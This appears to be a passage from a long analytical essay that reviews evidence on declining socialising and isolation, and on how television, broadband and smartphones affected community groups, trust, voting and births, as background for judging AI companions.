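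A fault that affected people at random would produce this pattern. To test this, Fischer changed a random 20 percent of the 1985 answers to "nobody". That put the share without a confidant at 27 percent, close to the 25 percent in the actual 2004 data. He could not identify the fault. One possible cause was the preceding set of questions, in which interviewers asked people about every organisation they belonged to, then for the address of one and its leader's telephone number. People may have learned that every name they gave led to more questions. But those who belonged to no organisation were not asked these follow-up questions, and 34 percent of them named nobody, compared with 8 percent in 1987.

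McPherson and colleagues agreed that the 2004 data showed too many people with no confidants. In their reply, *Models and Marginals* (2009), they estimated how many there would be if everyone gained and lost confidants at a steady rate, and removed the excess from both years. The share with no confidants still rose, from 6 to 10 percent. They also pointed out that people who named at least one confidant named fewer than before. Based on the figures Fischer published, their average fell from about 3.3 names to 2.7. Randomly erasing some people's answers can't explain that drop, but it could have happened because respondents were tired or wary.

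Lee and Bearman later proposed that the bitter 2004 presidential election explained the shorter lists. That year's interviews ran from August to early January, whereas the other rounds took place in the spring and summer of years without a presidential election. People named the fewest confidants around the first televised debate between George W. Bush and John Kerry, on 30 September. Lee and Bearman think that people took "important matters" to mean politics, which most of them discuss with fewer people. In a separate survey experiment in 2006, people asked about political discussions gave an average of 2.14 names, compared with 2.74 for people asked about important matters.

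Later surveys suggest that little had changed since 1985, so a near-tripling of isolation isn't credible. The share of people with no confidant was back down to 13 percent in the 2010 General Social Survey. Pew Research Center's *What is associated with the size of discussion networks?* gives 12 percent from a separate survey. Both figures are slightly above the 1985 level, so isolation may have risen a little. The average number of confidants people named also fell, from 2.94 in 1985 to 2.42 in 2010.

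### More time alone

Time diaries avoid some of these problems because they cover a single day, and they also record who people were with. *A twenty-first century of solitude?* (Atalay, 2024) used the American Time Use Survey to calculate the share of time adults spent alone, excluding work, sleep and washing. The share rose from 43.5 percent in 2003 to 48.7 percent in 2019. Those exclusions leave about 11 hours a day, so the increase was a little over half an hour a day. Older diaries show an earlier rise of 4 percentage points between 1965 and 2003.

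The pandemic then cut contact between households. From May to December 2020, Americans spent 2.89 hours a day with people from outside their household, down from 4.43 in the same months of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Contact had not fully recovered by 2022. In Atalay's data, the share of time spent alone peaked at 50.7 percent in 2020 and was still 49.7 percent in 2022. The share spent with people from other households fell from 21.9 percent in 2003 to 17.3 percent in 2019 and 14.3 percent in 2022.

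The diaries count people as alone when nobody else is in the room, even if they are talking to someone on the phone. Atalay found that smaller households, an ageing population and the shift of social contact to phones and computers explain part of the increase in time alone, but that a substantial increase remains.

Peng and Bauldry (2025), in *In-person social isolation in the age of smartphones*, tried to separate the change over time from the effects of age and generation. They estimate that between 2003 and 2022, time alone outside work rose by about 42 minutes a day for women and 25 for men, with a faster rise from the mid-2010s. They had to assume that people are least alone at about 35, because a person's age and birth year together give the date, so the data can't separate the three effects without an assumption. They stress that age and generation matter more than the period. That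 is true of differences between people, since a woman of 79 spends far more time alone than one of 35, but the estimated rise already accounts for age and generation.

In the newest diaries, from 2025, Americans aged 15 and over spent 6.82 of their 14.97 waking hours alone, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Waking hours spent alone or with others, by selected characteristics*. These hours include work, so they aren't comparable with Atalay's figures. On an average day, 30 percent of people did some socialising, down from 38 percent in 2015. Those who did spent slightly longer at it, about 117 minutes compared with 108. The fall in average socialising time over the decade therefore came entirely from more days with no socialising. This fits people dropping some meetings better than everyone cutting their visits short.

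Socialising has declined most among young people. Pandey (2026), in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*, reports that 15- to 24-year-olds' socialising fell from an hour a day to 35 minutes over twenty years, so they no longer socialise more than the average American.

Some widely quoted figures are more dramatic because they end in 2020, when much of the US was avoiding other people on official advice. *National Trends for Social Connection*, a graphic from the US health department (HHS), shows in-person time with friends falling by 20 hours a month between 2003 and 2020, or about 40 minutes a day.

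### Alone, isolated or lonely

Social isolation, loneliness and time spent alone are different measures, and they have not moved together. *Social Connections and Loneliness in OECD Countries* (2025), a report from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, separates social isolation, which means having little contact or few relationships, from loneliness, the feeling that one's relationships fall short. A student in a crowded hall of residence may be lonely, and a widow who spends most of the day by herself may be content. Someone can also spend all day alone and see friends every evening, so time alone is not the same as isolation.

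| Measure | People and period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-work time spent alone | American adults, 2003–2022 | 43.5% to 49.7% |
| Meets friends in person every day | Europeans aged 16–24, 2006–2022 | 53% to 36% |
| No confidant named | American adults, 1985–2010 | 10% to 13% |
| Nobody to count on in trouble | 159 countries, 2009–2024 | 19.2% to 21.8% |
| Lonely most or all of the time | 22 European countries, 2018–2022 | 5.7% to 5.8% |
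| Never lonely in the past four weeks | 22 European countries, 2018–2022 | 59% to 51% |

Loneliness fell among middle-aged and older Americans between 1998 and 2018, during much of the period when time alone was rising (*Have Middle-Aged and Older Americans Become Lonelier?*). In Sweden, neither loneliness nor isolation among older people showed a significant trend over two to three decades (*National trends in loneliness and social isolation in older adults*).

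The OECD found almost no correlation between meeting friends every day and being lonely most of the time (−0.02, where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect inverse link). The figure is close to zero partly because both groups are small. Only about 12 percent of people meet friends daily, and 6 percent are lonely most of the time, so the correlation could not go below about −0.09 even if no one belonged to both groups. The result therefore doesn't prove that company has nothing to do with loneliness. A correlation of −0.02 means that roughly 5 percent of people who meet friends daily are lonely most of the time, compared with 6 percent of everyone else. The link is still weak, and it could reflect age or health.

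An AI companion could therefore make its user less lonely and more isolated at the same time. A survey that measured only loneliness would show an improvement.

### Other countries

The American trend is part of a wider one, at least among rich countries. In the European countries that the OECD compared, people have met friends and family in person less often since 2006, when the data begin, and have used phones and messages more. People aged 16 to 24 are an exception to the rise in calls and messages. The share who met friends daily fell from 53 percent in 2006 to 44 percent in 2015 and 36 percent in 2022, but the share who messaged or called friends daily stayed at about 64 percent between 2015 and 2022. By this measure, messages and calls did not make up for the lost meetings, though it doesn't capture changes in how many messages people send each day.

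Loneliness among young Europeans was low but also rose, from 3.3 percent in 2018 to 4.3 percent in 2022. The 2022 survey came soon after the lockdowns, and the OECD warns that they may have caused some of the increase.

Trends outside Europe are more mixed. *Global Trends and Disparities in Social Isolation* (Fuller-Rowell, Sultana and Kawachi, 2025) draws on Gallup surveys in which nearly 2.5 million people said whether they had friends or relatives to count on in trouble. The share with no one to count on was stable from 2009 to 2019, jumped in 2020 and had not come back down by 2024. Over the whole period, it rose in 87 countries and fell in 60. Europe was among the regions where it fell most, so Europeans seem to have met less often without losing the people they could call in an emergency.

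Loneliness is more common in poor countries than in rich ones, where screens are more widespread. The World Health Organization's *From loneliness to social connection* (2025) estimates that about 24 percent of people in low-income countries feel lonely, compared with 11 percent in rich countries.

### What happens when ties weaken?

Most of the evidence on the consequences of weak social ties is correlational, as the OECD acknowledges, and causation often runs both ways. For example, losing a job can make people lonely, and lonely people are more likely to become depressed and then struggle to find work.

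The largest claims concern health. The WHO Commission on Social Connection linked loneliness to more than 871,000 deaths a year (WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025)), or about 1.4 percent of all deaths worldwide. Such estimates usually combine the number of lonely people with their additional risk of dying, so they depend on the assumption that loneliness causes that risk.

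The additional risk is well documented. In 2015 the psychologist Julianne Holt-Lunstad and her colleagues pooled 70 studies that had followed people over time. The odds of dying during the study were about 29 percent higher for socially isolated people and 26 percent higher for lonely people. Some of this difference may reflect illness, which keeps people at home. Many of the studies adjusted for health at the start, but they could not measure all of it, and researchers cannot randomly assign people to years of loneliness to isolate its effect. Comparisons between countries offer mixed support. Kenworthy's *Social connections* finds that countries where people see their friends often tend to have fewer suicides, but no higher life expectancy.

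If isolation and loneliness each shorten lives, an AI companion that relieves loneliness but keeps its user at home could improve or harm their health. Existing studies can't show which, because nearly all the participants who weren't lonely got their companionship from other people.

There is some better evidence on mood. In Atalay's data, the same person reports being less happy during activities done alone than during those done with others. Gloomy people spending more time alone can't explain this difference, though it could arise because people withdraw when they are tired or upset.

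For communities, the strongest evidence comes from a natural experiment on crime, published by the economists Bryan Stuart and Evan Taylor in 2021. When African Americans left the South during the twentieth century, people from some towns mostly followed one another to the same northern city, while people from other towns scattered. Some cities therefore received many newcomers who already knew each other, for reasons that had little to do with the city. Between 1970 and 2009, cities with more of these ties had less crime, and an increase of one standard deviation in connectedness reduced murders by about 21 percent. Even people who knew none of the migrants benefited from the lower crime, which is the kind of spillover that the argument for worry depends on. But the study compared whole communities with strong or weak shared roots, so its figure is a poor guide to the effect of losing a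 few minutes' socialising a day.

Evidence on other kinds of collective action is weaker. The OECD cites research that found that places with strong local ties cope better with natural disasters, and that lonely people differ from others in how they vote and take part in civic life. Both findings are associations, so other factors could help explain them. For example, a town with strong ties may also have more money or a better council.

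Low trust is even harder to explain by people spending less time together. Americans' trust in one another fell over decades when the number of evenings they spent with friends and relatives barely changed. Sweden and Finland have unusually large shares of people living alone, yet they rank near the top of the world for trust. Honest officials and low inequality may matter more for trust than how often people socialize. If so, AI could considerably reduce the time people spend with friends without much effect on trust between strangers.

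### What the earlier decline means for judging AI

The average time Americans spend socialising each day has been falling by about half a minute a year. If that continues, it will be between 32 and 33 minutes in 2030, even if AI has no effect. If Americans socialise less in 2030 than they did before chatbots, that would therefore not be evidence against chatbots. Using AI for company probably takes up less than a minute of the average day, so it can directly replace no more socialising than the existing trend removes in about two years.

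Comparisons between age groups are also easy to misread. Young adults are the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support, and young people have lost the most time with friends. But the share of young Europeans who met friends daily had already fallen by 17 percentage points by 2022. Comparing age groups will therefore show a strong link between AI use and reduced socialising, whether or not AI contributes to it. Loneliness may also lead some people to use chatbots, since Folk and Dunn found that lonely people were more likely to turn to them later.

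The earlier decline also doesn't rule out AI as a cause. One would expect people to go back to seeing friends from other households after the pandemic, and that recovery could hide a loss caused by AI. If the recovery never comes, AI will be one possible cause among several, along with working from home and better television. The evidence that AI is a cause would be stronger if social contact fell faster than it did before AI and the drop was concentrated among people who took up chatbots for reasons unrelated to their social lives.

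The decline could also make AI's effect on social ties larger or smaller. Members of groups that already struggle to gather, like the half-empty Friday circle, are easier to persuade to stay at home. But 70 percent of Americans now don't socialise as a main activity on a given day, and if a friend had already stopped coming, an evening with a chatbot is more likely to replace television than time with that friend.

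## What did television and home internet do to community life?

Television reduced participation in community groups in the places where researchers have best isolated its effect. In Indonesian villages that received more channels, people took part in fewer groups and trusted one another less, although the villages lost no more public money to corruption. The findings on home broadband are less consistent. It seems to have reduced participation in organisations in Britain but not in East Germany, and researchers found no clear drop in time with friends in either country. Both technologies are useful precedents for AI companionship because nearly everyone adopted them, largely for private enjoyment.

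### Putnam's case against television

Putnam thought that television and other electronic entertainment might account for about a quarter of the civic decline he described in *Bowling Alone*. The timing fitted this explanation. The share of American homes with a television rose from about a tenth in 1950 to about nine tenths by the end of the decade, and the generations that grew up with television joined fewer groups than their parents had. Among otherwise similar people, each extra hour of television a day was also associated with roughly 10 percent less civic activity, such as attending public meetings or serving on a committee.

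That is only a correlation, and some people may watch more television because their bowling league has folded. The economist Benjamin Olken notes in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009) that Putnam relied on a single study to show that television was the cause.

In a study published in 1986, the psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues compared three Canadian towns. One, which they called Notel, had no television until 1973 because its valley blocked the signal. The second already had one channel and the third had several. Before television arrived, people in Notel took part in more community activities than people in the other towns, especially in sport. Two years after it arrived, their participation had fallen.

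This natural experiment took place in only one town, so an unrelated local event, such as the hockey coach moving away in 1974, might have produced similar figures.

### An extra channel in Java

Olken made a similar comparison across about 600 villages in East and Central Java. Television stations there aimed their signals at big cities such as Surabaya. A village with a clear line of sight to the city got a good picture, while a nearby village behind a mountain did not. Olken compared villages within the same district and adjusted for altitude and distance from town. After he excluded two areas with extreme reception, the number of channels a village received in 2003 was largely unrelated to its schools, mosques or clubs in 1990, before private television arrived.

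These villages had about 179 groups each, or one for every 15 adults. The groups included religious study circles, neighbourhood associations, work parties that repaired paths, and savings clubs whose members took turns receiving the pooled money. People watched television for about two hours a day and listened to the radio for one. Villages with good television reception usually had good radio reception too, so Olken could measure only the combined effect.

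| Measure | Change with each extra channel |
|---|---|
| Time spent on television and radio | 14 minutes more a day |
| Social groups in the village | 7% fewer |
| Attendance at group meetings, according to hamlet heads | 11% lower |
| Kinds of group each adult took part in | 4% fewer |
| Groups that ran a savings club | 14% fewer |
| Religious groups | No clear change |
| Share of adults who trust people in general (25% on average) | 4 percentage points lower |
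| Share who trust people in their own neighbourhood (71% on average) | No clear change |

Visits between households also fell, if anything, though not clearly in every analysis, so people don't seem to have replaced formal meetings with informal company. The fall was steepest for visits to and from households without a television. Olken suggests that people with a set increasingly preferred staying at home to visiting neighbours without one. If he is right, those neighbours lost company because of a device they didn't own, much as the friends without AI did in the Friday circle.

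The drop in trust is harder to explain by lost time. People with fewer groups to attend may have known less about the rest of the village, or the programmes may have made the world look less trustworthy. Trust in immediate neighbours, whom people could judge from experience, hardly changed.

An extra channel reached everyone in a village at once, so these estimates include the effects neighbours had on one another, which trials on individuals leave out.

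Olken checked the result with national surveys from before and after private television spread in 1993. Each extra channel reduced the share of people who had taken part in any of six kinds of group by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 54 percent. When he used only differences in reception caused by mountains, the drop was 8 points. Yet of the four kinds of group that the survey covered in villages, the typical village had 2.8 in 1990 and 3.2 in 2003. Television apparently held back a rise that had other causes, so anyone looking only at the national trend would have concluded that it did no harm.

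Not every check supported the main findings. In the Javanese villages, Olken found no effect on viewing or on groups when he used village heads' answers about which channels they could receive. He thinks the heads counted channels too fuzzy to watch. Religious groups did not decline in the Javanese data but did in the national surveys.

### Fewer people at the meeting, the same road

All the Javanese villages were about to build a short road with money from a government programme, so Olken could test whether weaker social capital led to worse government. Observers attended one planning meeting in each village and three more at which the builders had to account for their spending. Engineers then dug samples out of each finished road, checked local prices and wages, and estimated its actual cost. On average, about 24 percent of the reported spending was missing.

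Each extra channel cut attendance at these meetings by about 3 percent, or roughly one person from a typical meeting of about forty. The number of people who spoke, usually only about eight, did not change. The meetings were also just as likely to discuss corruption or take serious action, such as replacing a supplier. Olken estimates that the missing share of the money fell by 3 percentage points per channel, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 7 points to a rise of less than half a point. This apparent improvement is fragile, because the estimate loses statistical significance when he includes the outlying areas, though it still points towards less corruption.

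This matters for the fifth link in the argument for worry, that weaker ties lead to lost influence. Putnam had argued in his earlier work on Italy that places with more civic participation are better governed. In Java, participation and trust both fell, but the expected harm to governance did not follow. So even strong evidence that AI draws people away from clubs and meetings would not show that citizens had lost influence.

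One possible reason is that attendance had little influence on corruption. An earlier experiment by Olken in the same villages distributed extra invitations to the meetings, and the amount of missing money did not fall significantly. Telling villages that government auditors would certainly inspect the project cut the share of money that went missing by about 8 percentage points. Outside checks like these can work whether or not people attend meetings. Attendance also fell more among village officials and informal leaders than among ordinary residents, so it was not only onlookers who stayed at home.

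The result comes from meetings that lost only one person in forty, and a meeting that lost thirty might go very differently. Television could also have affected the road projects in some other way that offset the damage, and Olken calls it speculative to read the result as the effect of social capital on governance. He couldn't study voting because 99 percent of respondents said they had voted in the last national election.

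Television did affect voting in the United States. The economist Matthew Gentzkow used its staggered arrival in different cities to estimate, in 2006, that it explained between a quarter and a half of the fall in turnout since the 1950s. The effect was largest in midterm elections for Congress, which got heavy coverage in newspapers and very little on television. He suggested that people had switched from newspapers to television and ended up knowing less about politics. This kind of decline in political participation could happen without people seeing their friends any less.

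### What was on

Television may affect people through what it shows as well as by using up their time, and in Brazil the programmes seem to have mattered a great deal. The network Rede Globo reached different areas in different years, and its evening soap operas showed families far smaller than real ones. In 1970 the average Brazilian woman could expect to have almost six children, but of the leading female characters aged 50 or under in 115 of the serials, 72 percent had none and 21 percent had one.

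*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) found that access to the signal of Brazil's Globo network lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by about 6 percent, roughly as much as two more years of schooling would. Births did not start to fall before the signal arrived. A rival network that showed imported programmes had no significant effect, and Globo's effect was strongest among women close in age to the main characters. Parents in areas with the signal were also more likely to name their children after characters in that year's serials. Brazil's fertility rate halved between 1970 and 1991, so a 6 percent effect explains only a small part of the change.

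Cable television seems to have changed attitudes in rural India too. *The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) reported that women in villages that gained cable became less accepting of domestic violence and less likely to prefer sons. The evidence is thin, though. La Ferrara and colleagues report that only 21 of the study's 180 villages gained cable during the survey. *All You Need is Cable TV?* (Iversen and Palmer-Jones, 2019) reanalysed the data and reproduced most of the results, but found no effect on uneducated women, weaker effects on attitudes, and errors in the school enrolment figures.

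The clearest test of whether content matters is a randomised trial in Burkina Faso, where radio raised or lowered contraceptive use depending on what was broadcast. *The Media or the Message* (Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen, 2021) describes how 1,500 women were given radios while eight of 16 local stations broadcast a family planning campaign for two and a half years. Where there was no campaign, women who received a radio became 5.2 percentage points less likely to use contraception and held more conservative views about gender. In the campaign areas, use of modern contraception rose by 5.9 points.

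None of these three studies measured friendship or club membership, but their results suggest that it is risky to predict a technology's social effects from hours of use alone.

### Broadband in Britain and East Germany

People can watch films on the internet, as they do on television, but they can also use it to find a choir or arrange to meet. Putnam thought it could either worsen the civic decline or help to reverse it. Two natural experiments, both based on old telephone lines, had different results.

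British broadband long ran over copper wires from the 1930s, and the signal weakened with distance from the local telephone exchange. Distance had not affected phone calls, but it limited a household's internet speed. Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2021), in *Broadband Internet and Social Capital*, combined a map of the exchanges with surveys that had followed the same people for up to two decades. After broadband took off in 2005, people who lived 1.8 kilometres closer to their exchange became 4.7 percent less likely to take part in any of the organisations studied. The fall was 19 percent for political parties and about 10 percent for voluntary service groups, although few people had belonged to either.

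Friendship held up better. Geraci and colleagues found no significant effect on trust or on how often people met friends or talked to neighbours. The estimate for meeting friends is fairly precise. Living 1.8 kilometres closer to the telephone exchange could have reduced the share of people who met friends at least weekly, which was 46 percent, by about one percentage point at most. The data on these questions end in 2008, before most people had smartphones or used social media.

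The British effect is oddly large. In the same surveys, living one kilometre closer to the exchange raised the share of people who reported having broadband at home by only half a percentage point, yet it lowered participation in organisations by 0.7 points. Even if everyone who gained broadband had quit their organisations because of it, that would not explain the whole drop. The effect must come mostly from faster connections among people who were already online, unless it reflects something else about living near an exchange. People near exchanges were not already dropping out before broadband arrived, which counts against that alternative. Many respondents also didn't know what kind of connection they had, so the true difference in access may have been larger.

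The German study, *Surfing Alone?* by Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann, made use of a telephone company's mistake. After reunification, the state telephone company laid what was then the most advanced fibre network in 213 areas of East Germany. The lines turned out to be incompatible with DSL, the technology that later brought broadband to most German homes, so many households in these areas had very slow connections for years. *Surfing Alone?* compared about 3,000 people inside and outside these areas.

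Between 2001 and 2008, people in the areas with the wrong cables became less socially active relative to everyone else, by 0.11 standard deviations on an index that covered evenings out, visits, volunteering and politics. This suggests that broadband increased social activity, but the size of the implied effect is hard to believe. The wrong cables lowered the share of people with broadband by only 8 percentage points, so to explain the gap, getting broadband would have to raise a person's social activity by about 1.3 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to the top tenth. People in those areas had also scored slightly higher on most of the measures in 2001, so part of their relative decline may have been a drift back towards the average.

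Large harm is unlikely, because the 95 percent confidence interval excludes a loss of more than about 0.16 standard deviations. A simpler comparison of people across Germany before and after they got broadband found slightly more volunteering and more trips to the theatre and cinema. The only measure that fell was socialising with friends and relatives, and that decline was not clear. Deutsche Telekom, which sells broadband, partly funded the research.

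Geraci and colleagues suggest that people in the two countries used the internet differently. In 2005, Britons were more likely to shop and play games online, while Germans were more likely to look for information and keep in touch with others. Germans also did more voluntary work to begin with. This fits the evidence that content matters, but the two countries differ in many other ways, and the researchers looked for the explanation after seeing the results. The effect can also change over time within one country. In Italy, according to research they cite, broadband at first reduced political engagement, and social media later revived it.

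### How well does the comparison fit AI?

AI company should have had almost no effect on community life so far, judging only by the time people spend on it. Olken estimates that each extra minute of television and radio a day was associated with 0.44 percent fewer groups in a village. At that rate, an average of three minutes of AI company a day would mean about 1.3 percent fewer groups, and an average below one minute less than half a percent fewer. This calculation is crude because it applies a rate from Javanese villages to other countries and assumes that a minute with a chatbot displaces as much as a minute of television.

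That second assumption is doubtful because a chatbot replies. A woman might have watched television on an evening when she would otherwise have seen her sister, but if her marriage was in trouble, she still needed her sister to talk to. A chatbot can replace that conversation as well as fill the evening. The finding that British friendships survived broadband is therefore weak reassurance about AI. Television and broadband drew people away from committees and associations, whereas a chatbot competes most directly with the friend who listens. It might harm clubs less than close friendships, because it can't play in goal or set up chairs in the village hall.

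AI also adapts to each user. Millions of Brazilians watched the same childless heroines, which probably helped the serials change ideas about a normal family. A chatbot, by contrast, may encourage one user to patch up a quarrel with a friend and tell another that the friend was in the wrong. These influences could largely cancel out across a population, unless most chatbots share a tendency, such as agreeing with the user. People can also watch television with their families and discuss it with colleagues, while chatbot conversations are usually private.

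The same adaptability could also help people stay in touch. Unlike a television, a chatbot with a memory could notice that a user hasn't mentioned his brother for a month and offer to help him write a message. Dunn's experiment on hard conversations suggests that this kind of help can work, and in Burkina Faso, changing the radio programming was enough to reverse radio's effect. How companies design chatbots could therefore matter as much as how long people use them. But the change in Burkina Faso took a deliberate campaign, and a company would need some reason to make a similar effort.

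### Earlier panics about technology

People have worried about new pastimes for centuries. Eighteenth-century writers warned of a mania for reading novels. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. The psychologist Amy Orben cites Preston's work as an example in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020).

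In Orben's account, the cycle begins when a new technology spreads among the young and adults become alarmed. Politicians take up the concern and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have little theory to carry over from the last technology, so they spend years on basic questions such as how many hours of use are harmful. Before they can give useful advice, another technology arrives and attention shifts to that.

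Parents and newspapers worried about radio too, so their alarm about chatbots is weak evidence that chatbots are harmful. A correlation between chatbot use and loneliness also calls for caution, because each round of this cycle produces many similar results.

But Orben describes how people react to technologies, and a panicked reaction can still be partly right. Television did leave Javanese villages with fewer groups and keep some Americans from voting. Most earlier panics were also about harm to the users themselves, such as addiction or bad morals among children. If those fears were exaggerated, that is only weak evidence against the separate claim that contented users leave other people with less company.

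Her complaint about slow research also applies to this claim. Olken published his evidence on television and community groups in 2009, about fifty years after nine in ten American homes had a television.

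## Have smartphones reduced marriage and births?

Births have fallen in most rich countries since about 2007, the year the iPhone went on sale, and two pairs of economists have argued that smartphones caused much of the fall. Their evidence makes it plausible that smartphones reduced births to teenagers and women in their early twenties, but it doesn't establish by how much, and several of the estimates are too large to take at face value. The case that smartphones reduced marriage is weaker, because Americans began marrying less long before smartphones existed.

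### Fewer couples and fewer children

The total fertility rate is the number of children the average woman would have if each year's birth rates held throughout her life. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. In the typical OECD country, the rate fell from 1.71 in 2007 to 1.44 in 2023, according to Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's *Wide and Shallow* (2026). The US rate fell from 2.12 to 1.62, and South Korea had the lowest rate in the group, at 0.72. Fertility was already below 2.1 in 32 of the 38 countries in 2007, but rich countries' birth rates had been recovering for several years before they began to fall again.

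In the United States, birth rates fell most among young women. Between 2007 and 2024, they dropped by 70 percent at ages 15–19 and 47 percent at 20–24, but by only 7 percent at 30–34, and they rose by 14 percent at 35–39 (Myers and Hooper, *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, 2026). Part of the decline comes from women having children later, but delay doesn't seem to explain all of it. Women born in 1990 had an average of 1.62 children by age 33 and would end up with about 2.0 at 2023 birth rates, compared with 2.16 for women born in 1975.

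Marriage has been declining for decades. The share of 40-year-old Americans who had never married rose from 6 percent in 1980 to 25 percent in 2021. Among those aged 25 to 44, the married share fell from 64 to 54 percent between 2003 and 2024, while the share with no partner rose from 29 to 35 percent. The remaining difference of about four points presumably reflects an increase in unmarried couples living together.

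*Wide and Shallow* attributes 70 percent of the fall in children per American adult to fewer people being married, and 30 percent to married people having fewer children (an average of 1.55 in 2024, down from 1.66 in 2003). The calculation appears to leave out the children of unmarried parents. If so, it overstates how much of the fall comes from there being fewer couples.

Births have fallen in different ways in other countries. In South Korea, the main cause was first smaller families, then fewer marriages in the next generation, and then married couples having no children. In Finland, about three quarters of the fall in first births since 2010 happened among people who already had partners. A technology that kept people from forming couples could therefore explain much of the American decline but little of the Finnish one, unless it also affected existing couples.

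### One phone on one network

Caitlin Myers, an economist at Middlebury College, and Ezekiel Hooper used Apple's exclusive deal with AT&T to separate the effect of smartphones from everything else that changed after 2007. From June 2007 to February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only on AT&T's network, which covered all of South Dakota, for example, and none of Montana. Myers and Hooper compared 914 counties where AT&T's mobile broadband reached more than 90 percent of residents with 1,399 counties where it reached fewer than 10 percent.

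Between 2007 and 2011, the teenage birth rate fell by 26.0 percent in counties covered by AT&T's network and 13.8 percent in the others. The difference can't all be attributed to the iPhone, because AT&T had built its network where more customers lived. In the average covered county, 66 percent of people lived in urban areas, compared with 28 percent in the average uncovered county, and urban births may have been falling faster anyway.

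Myers and Hooper tried to make the comparison fairer in two ways. In one version, they gave more weight to uncovered counties that resembled the covered ones in racial make-up, urbanisation and voting, and in the other, to those where births had followed a similar path before the iPhone. The table shows how much lower births were in the covered counties, on average, in 2008–2011.

| Mother's age | Matched on county characteristics | Matched on earlier birth trends |
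|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| 20–24 | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| 25–29 | 1.0% (not significant) | 1.3% |
| 30–34 | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| 35–39 | 1.4% (not significant) | 1.3% |
| 40–44 | 6.4% (not significant) | 2.5% |

Myers and Hooper report that coverage by AT&T's rivals Verizon and Sprint made no difference to births at ages 15 to 24 in 2008 and 2009, which suggests that the AT&T results don't just reflect something about places with good mobile coverage. Both rivals began selling Android phones in late 2009, and by 2011 teenage births were lower in their areas too. This pattern points to an effect of smartphones in general rather than iPhones in particular.

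The general fertility rate, the number of births in a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, stayed between 65 and 70 from 1980 to 2007 and had dropped to 54 by 2024. Myers and Hooper estimated how many births each county would have had with no AT&T coverage, then added up the results. The national rate fell by 6.2 births per 1,000 women between 2007 and 2011. Their main claim is that the iPhone accounts for 2.1 to 3.2 of those births, or 33 to 52 percent of the decline.

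That range covers only the first four years of a decline that has lasted at least seventeen. It also counts births that didn't happen among women aged 30 to 44, whose birth rate rose slightly, from 50.4 to 50.8. Myers and Hooper calculate that this rate would have reached at least 52.2 without the iPhone. Among women under 30, the estimated share is lower, at 20 to 35 percent.

### Could so few phones do so much?

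Only 1.6 percent of American adults had an iPhone in 2008, and 5.5 percent in 2010. The economist Tyler Cowen gives these figures in *A simple reason for skepticism about the iPhones/fertility link* (2026), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, and says he can't see how so few phones could explain a third to a half of the decline in fertility.

Early iPhones also did much less than today's. The demographer Jennifer Dowd points out in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?* that the App Store opened only in July 2008 and Instagram in October 2010, and that the first model's connection was too slow to stream video. Yet the version matched on earlier trends shows a sizeable drop in teenage births as early as 2008, when about a fifth of the babies born had been conceived before the iPhone went on sale.

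Myers and Hooper anticipated the objection and replied that ownership was higher among the young and that a phone can affect people other than its owner. By May 2011, about 14 percent of women and 15 percent of men aged 20 to 24 in AT&T areas had an iPhone. If couples formed at random, 27 percent of them would have included at least one owner. Those couples would have needed to have 14 to 37 percent fewer babies to produce the estimated fall in births at that age in 2011. Among teenagers, couples with an iPhone would have needed to have 40 to 56 percent fewer.

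These are big effects for a phone to have on a couple, and they should probably be bigger, because most babies born in 2011 were conceived in 2010, when fewer people had iPhones. Spillovers would make them smaller. Myers and Hooper suggest that if phone owners stop throwing parties, people who would have met there never become couples, even if neither has an iPhone. A social multiplier of about two, like the one for the Dartmouth dormitories, would halve the effect needed for each couple with a phone. The economist Michael Cameron still finds the implied spillovers implausibly large in *my take on that iphone fertility paper* (2026), a post on his blog Sex, Drugs and Economics.

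### Recession and city life

The Great Recession began in December 2007, six months after the iPhone went on sale, and the housing crash hit cities especially hard. Myers and Hooper adjusted for local unemployment, poverty, income and house prices. Dowd doubts this is enough, because the same rise in unemployment may affect births differently in a rich city and a poor rural county.

Myers has a good argument that the recession doesn't explain the whole decline. Economists expected births to recover with the economy, as they had after earlier downturns, but births stayed low, she told NPR in *Can smartphones help explain the drop in birth rates?* (2026). However, her estimates come from 2008 to 2011, when the recession would have mattered most, and something else could have kept births low afterwards.

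Differences between urban and rural areas are a related problem. Cameron cites official figures showing that the total fertility rate fell by 18 percent in large metropolitan counties and 12 percent in rural ones between 2007 and 2017. The weighting should account for this difference, but few places without AT&T coverage closely resembled places with it. After matching on county characteristics, the 1,399 uncovered counties provided only as much statistical information as 77 equally weighted ones, so a few unusual years in a handful of heavily weighted counties could change the result. Cameron also mentions a slowdown in Hispanic immigration and easier access to the morning-after pill for 17-year-olds from 2009, although Myers and Hooper adjusted for related measures of both.

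Another check was to pretend that the iPhone had arrived several years early, when it should have had no effect. The version matched on earlier trends mostly passed, but the other did badly, because in five of the six age groups its largest false effect was bigger than its estimated effect for 2008.

Dowd is also less impressed by the tests on rival networks. She notes that Verizon coverage predicted fewer births among women aged 25 to 39 before Verizon had Android phones, and that Sprint coverage did the same at ages 20 to 24. The Sprint result conflicts with Myers and Hooper's description of their findings at that age. Dowd proposes testing whether AT&T coverage also predicts things the iPhone shouldn't have caused, such as home repossessions or drug overdoses. If it does, the recession is the more likely explanation.

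In a comment under Dowd's post, the researchers agreed that it would be better if chance had decided who got smartphones, and said they were revising the paper. They have added a longer period before the iPhone, separate estimates by how urban a county is, and adjustments that let birth trends differ with population density, and they describe the results as reassuring. These are the right checks for the objection about cities, but they would do less to rule out the possibility that a recession happened to hit AT&T's areas harder than equally urban areas elsewhere.

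### A tipping point for teenagers

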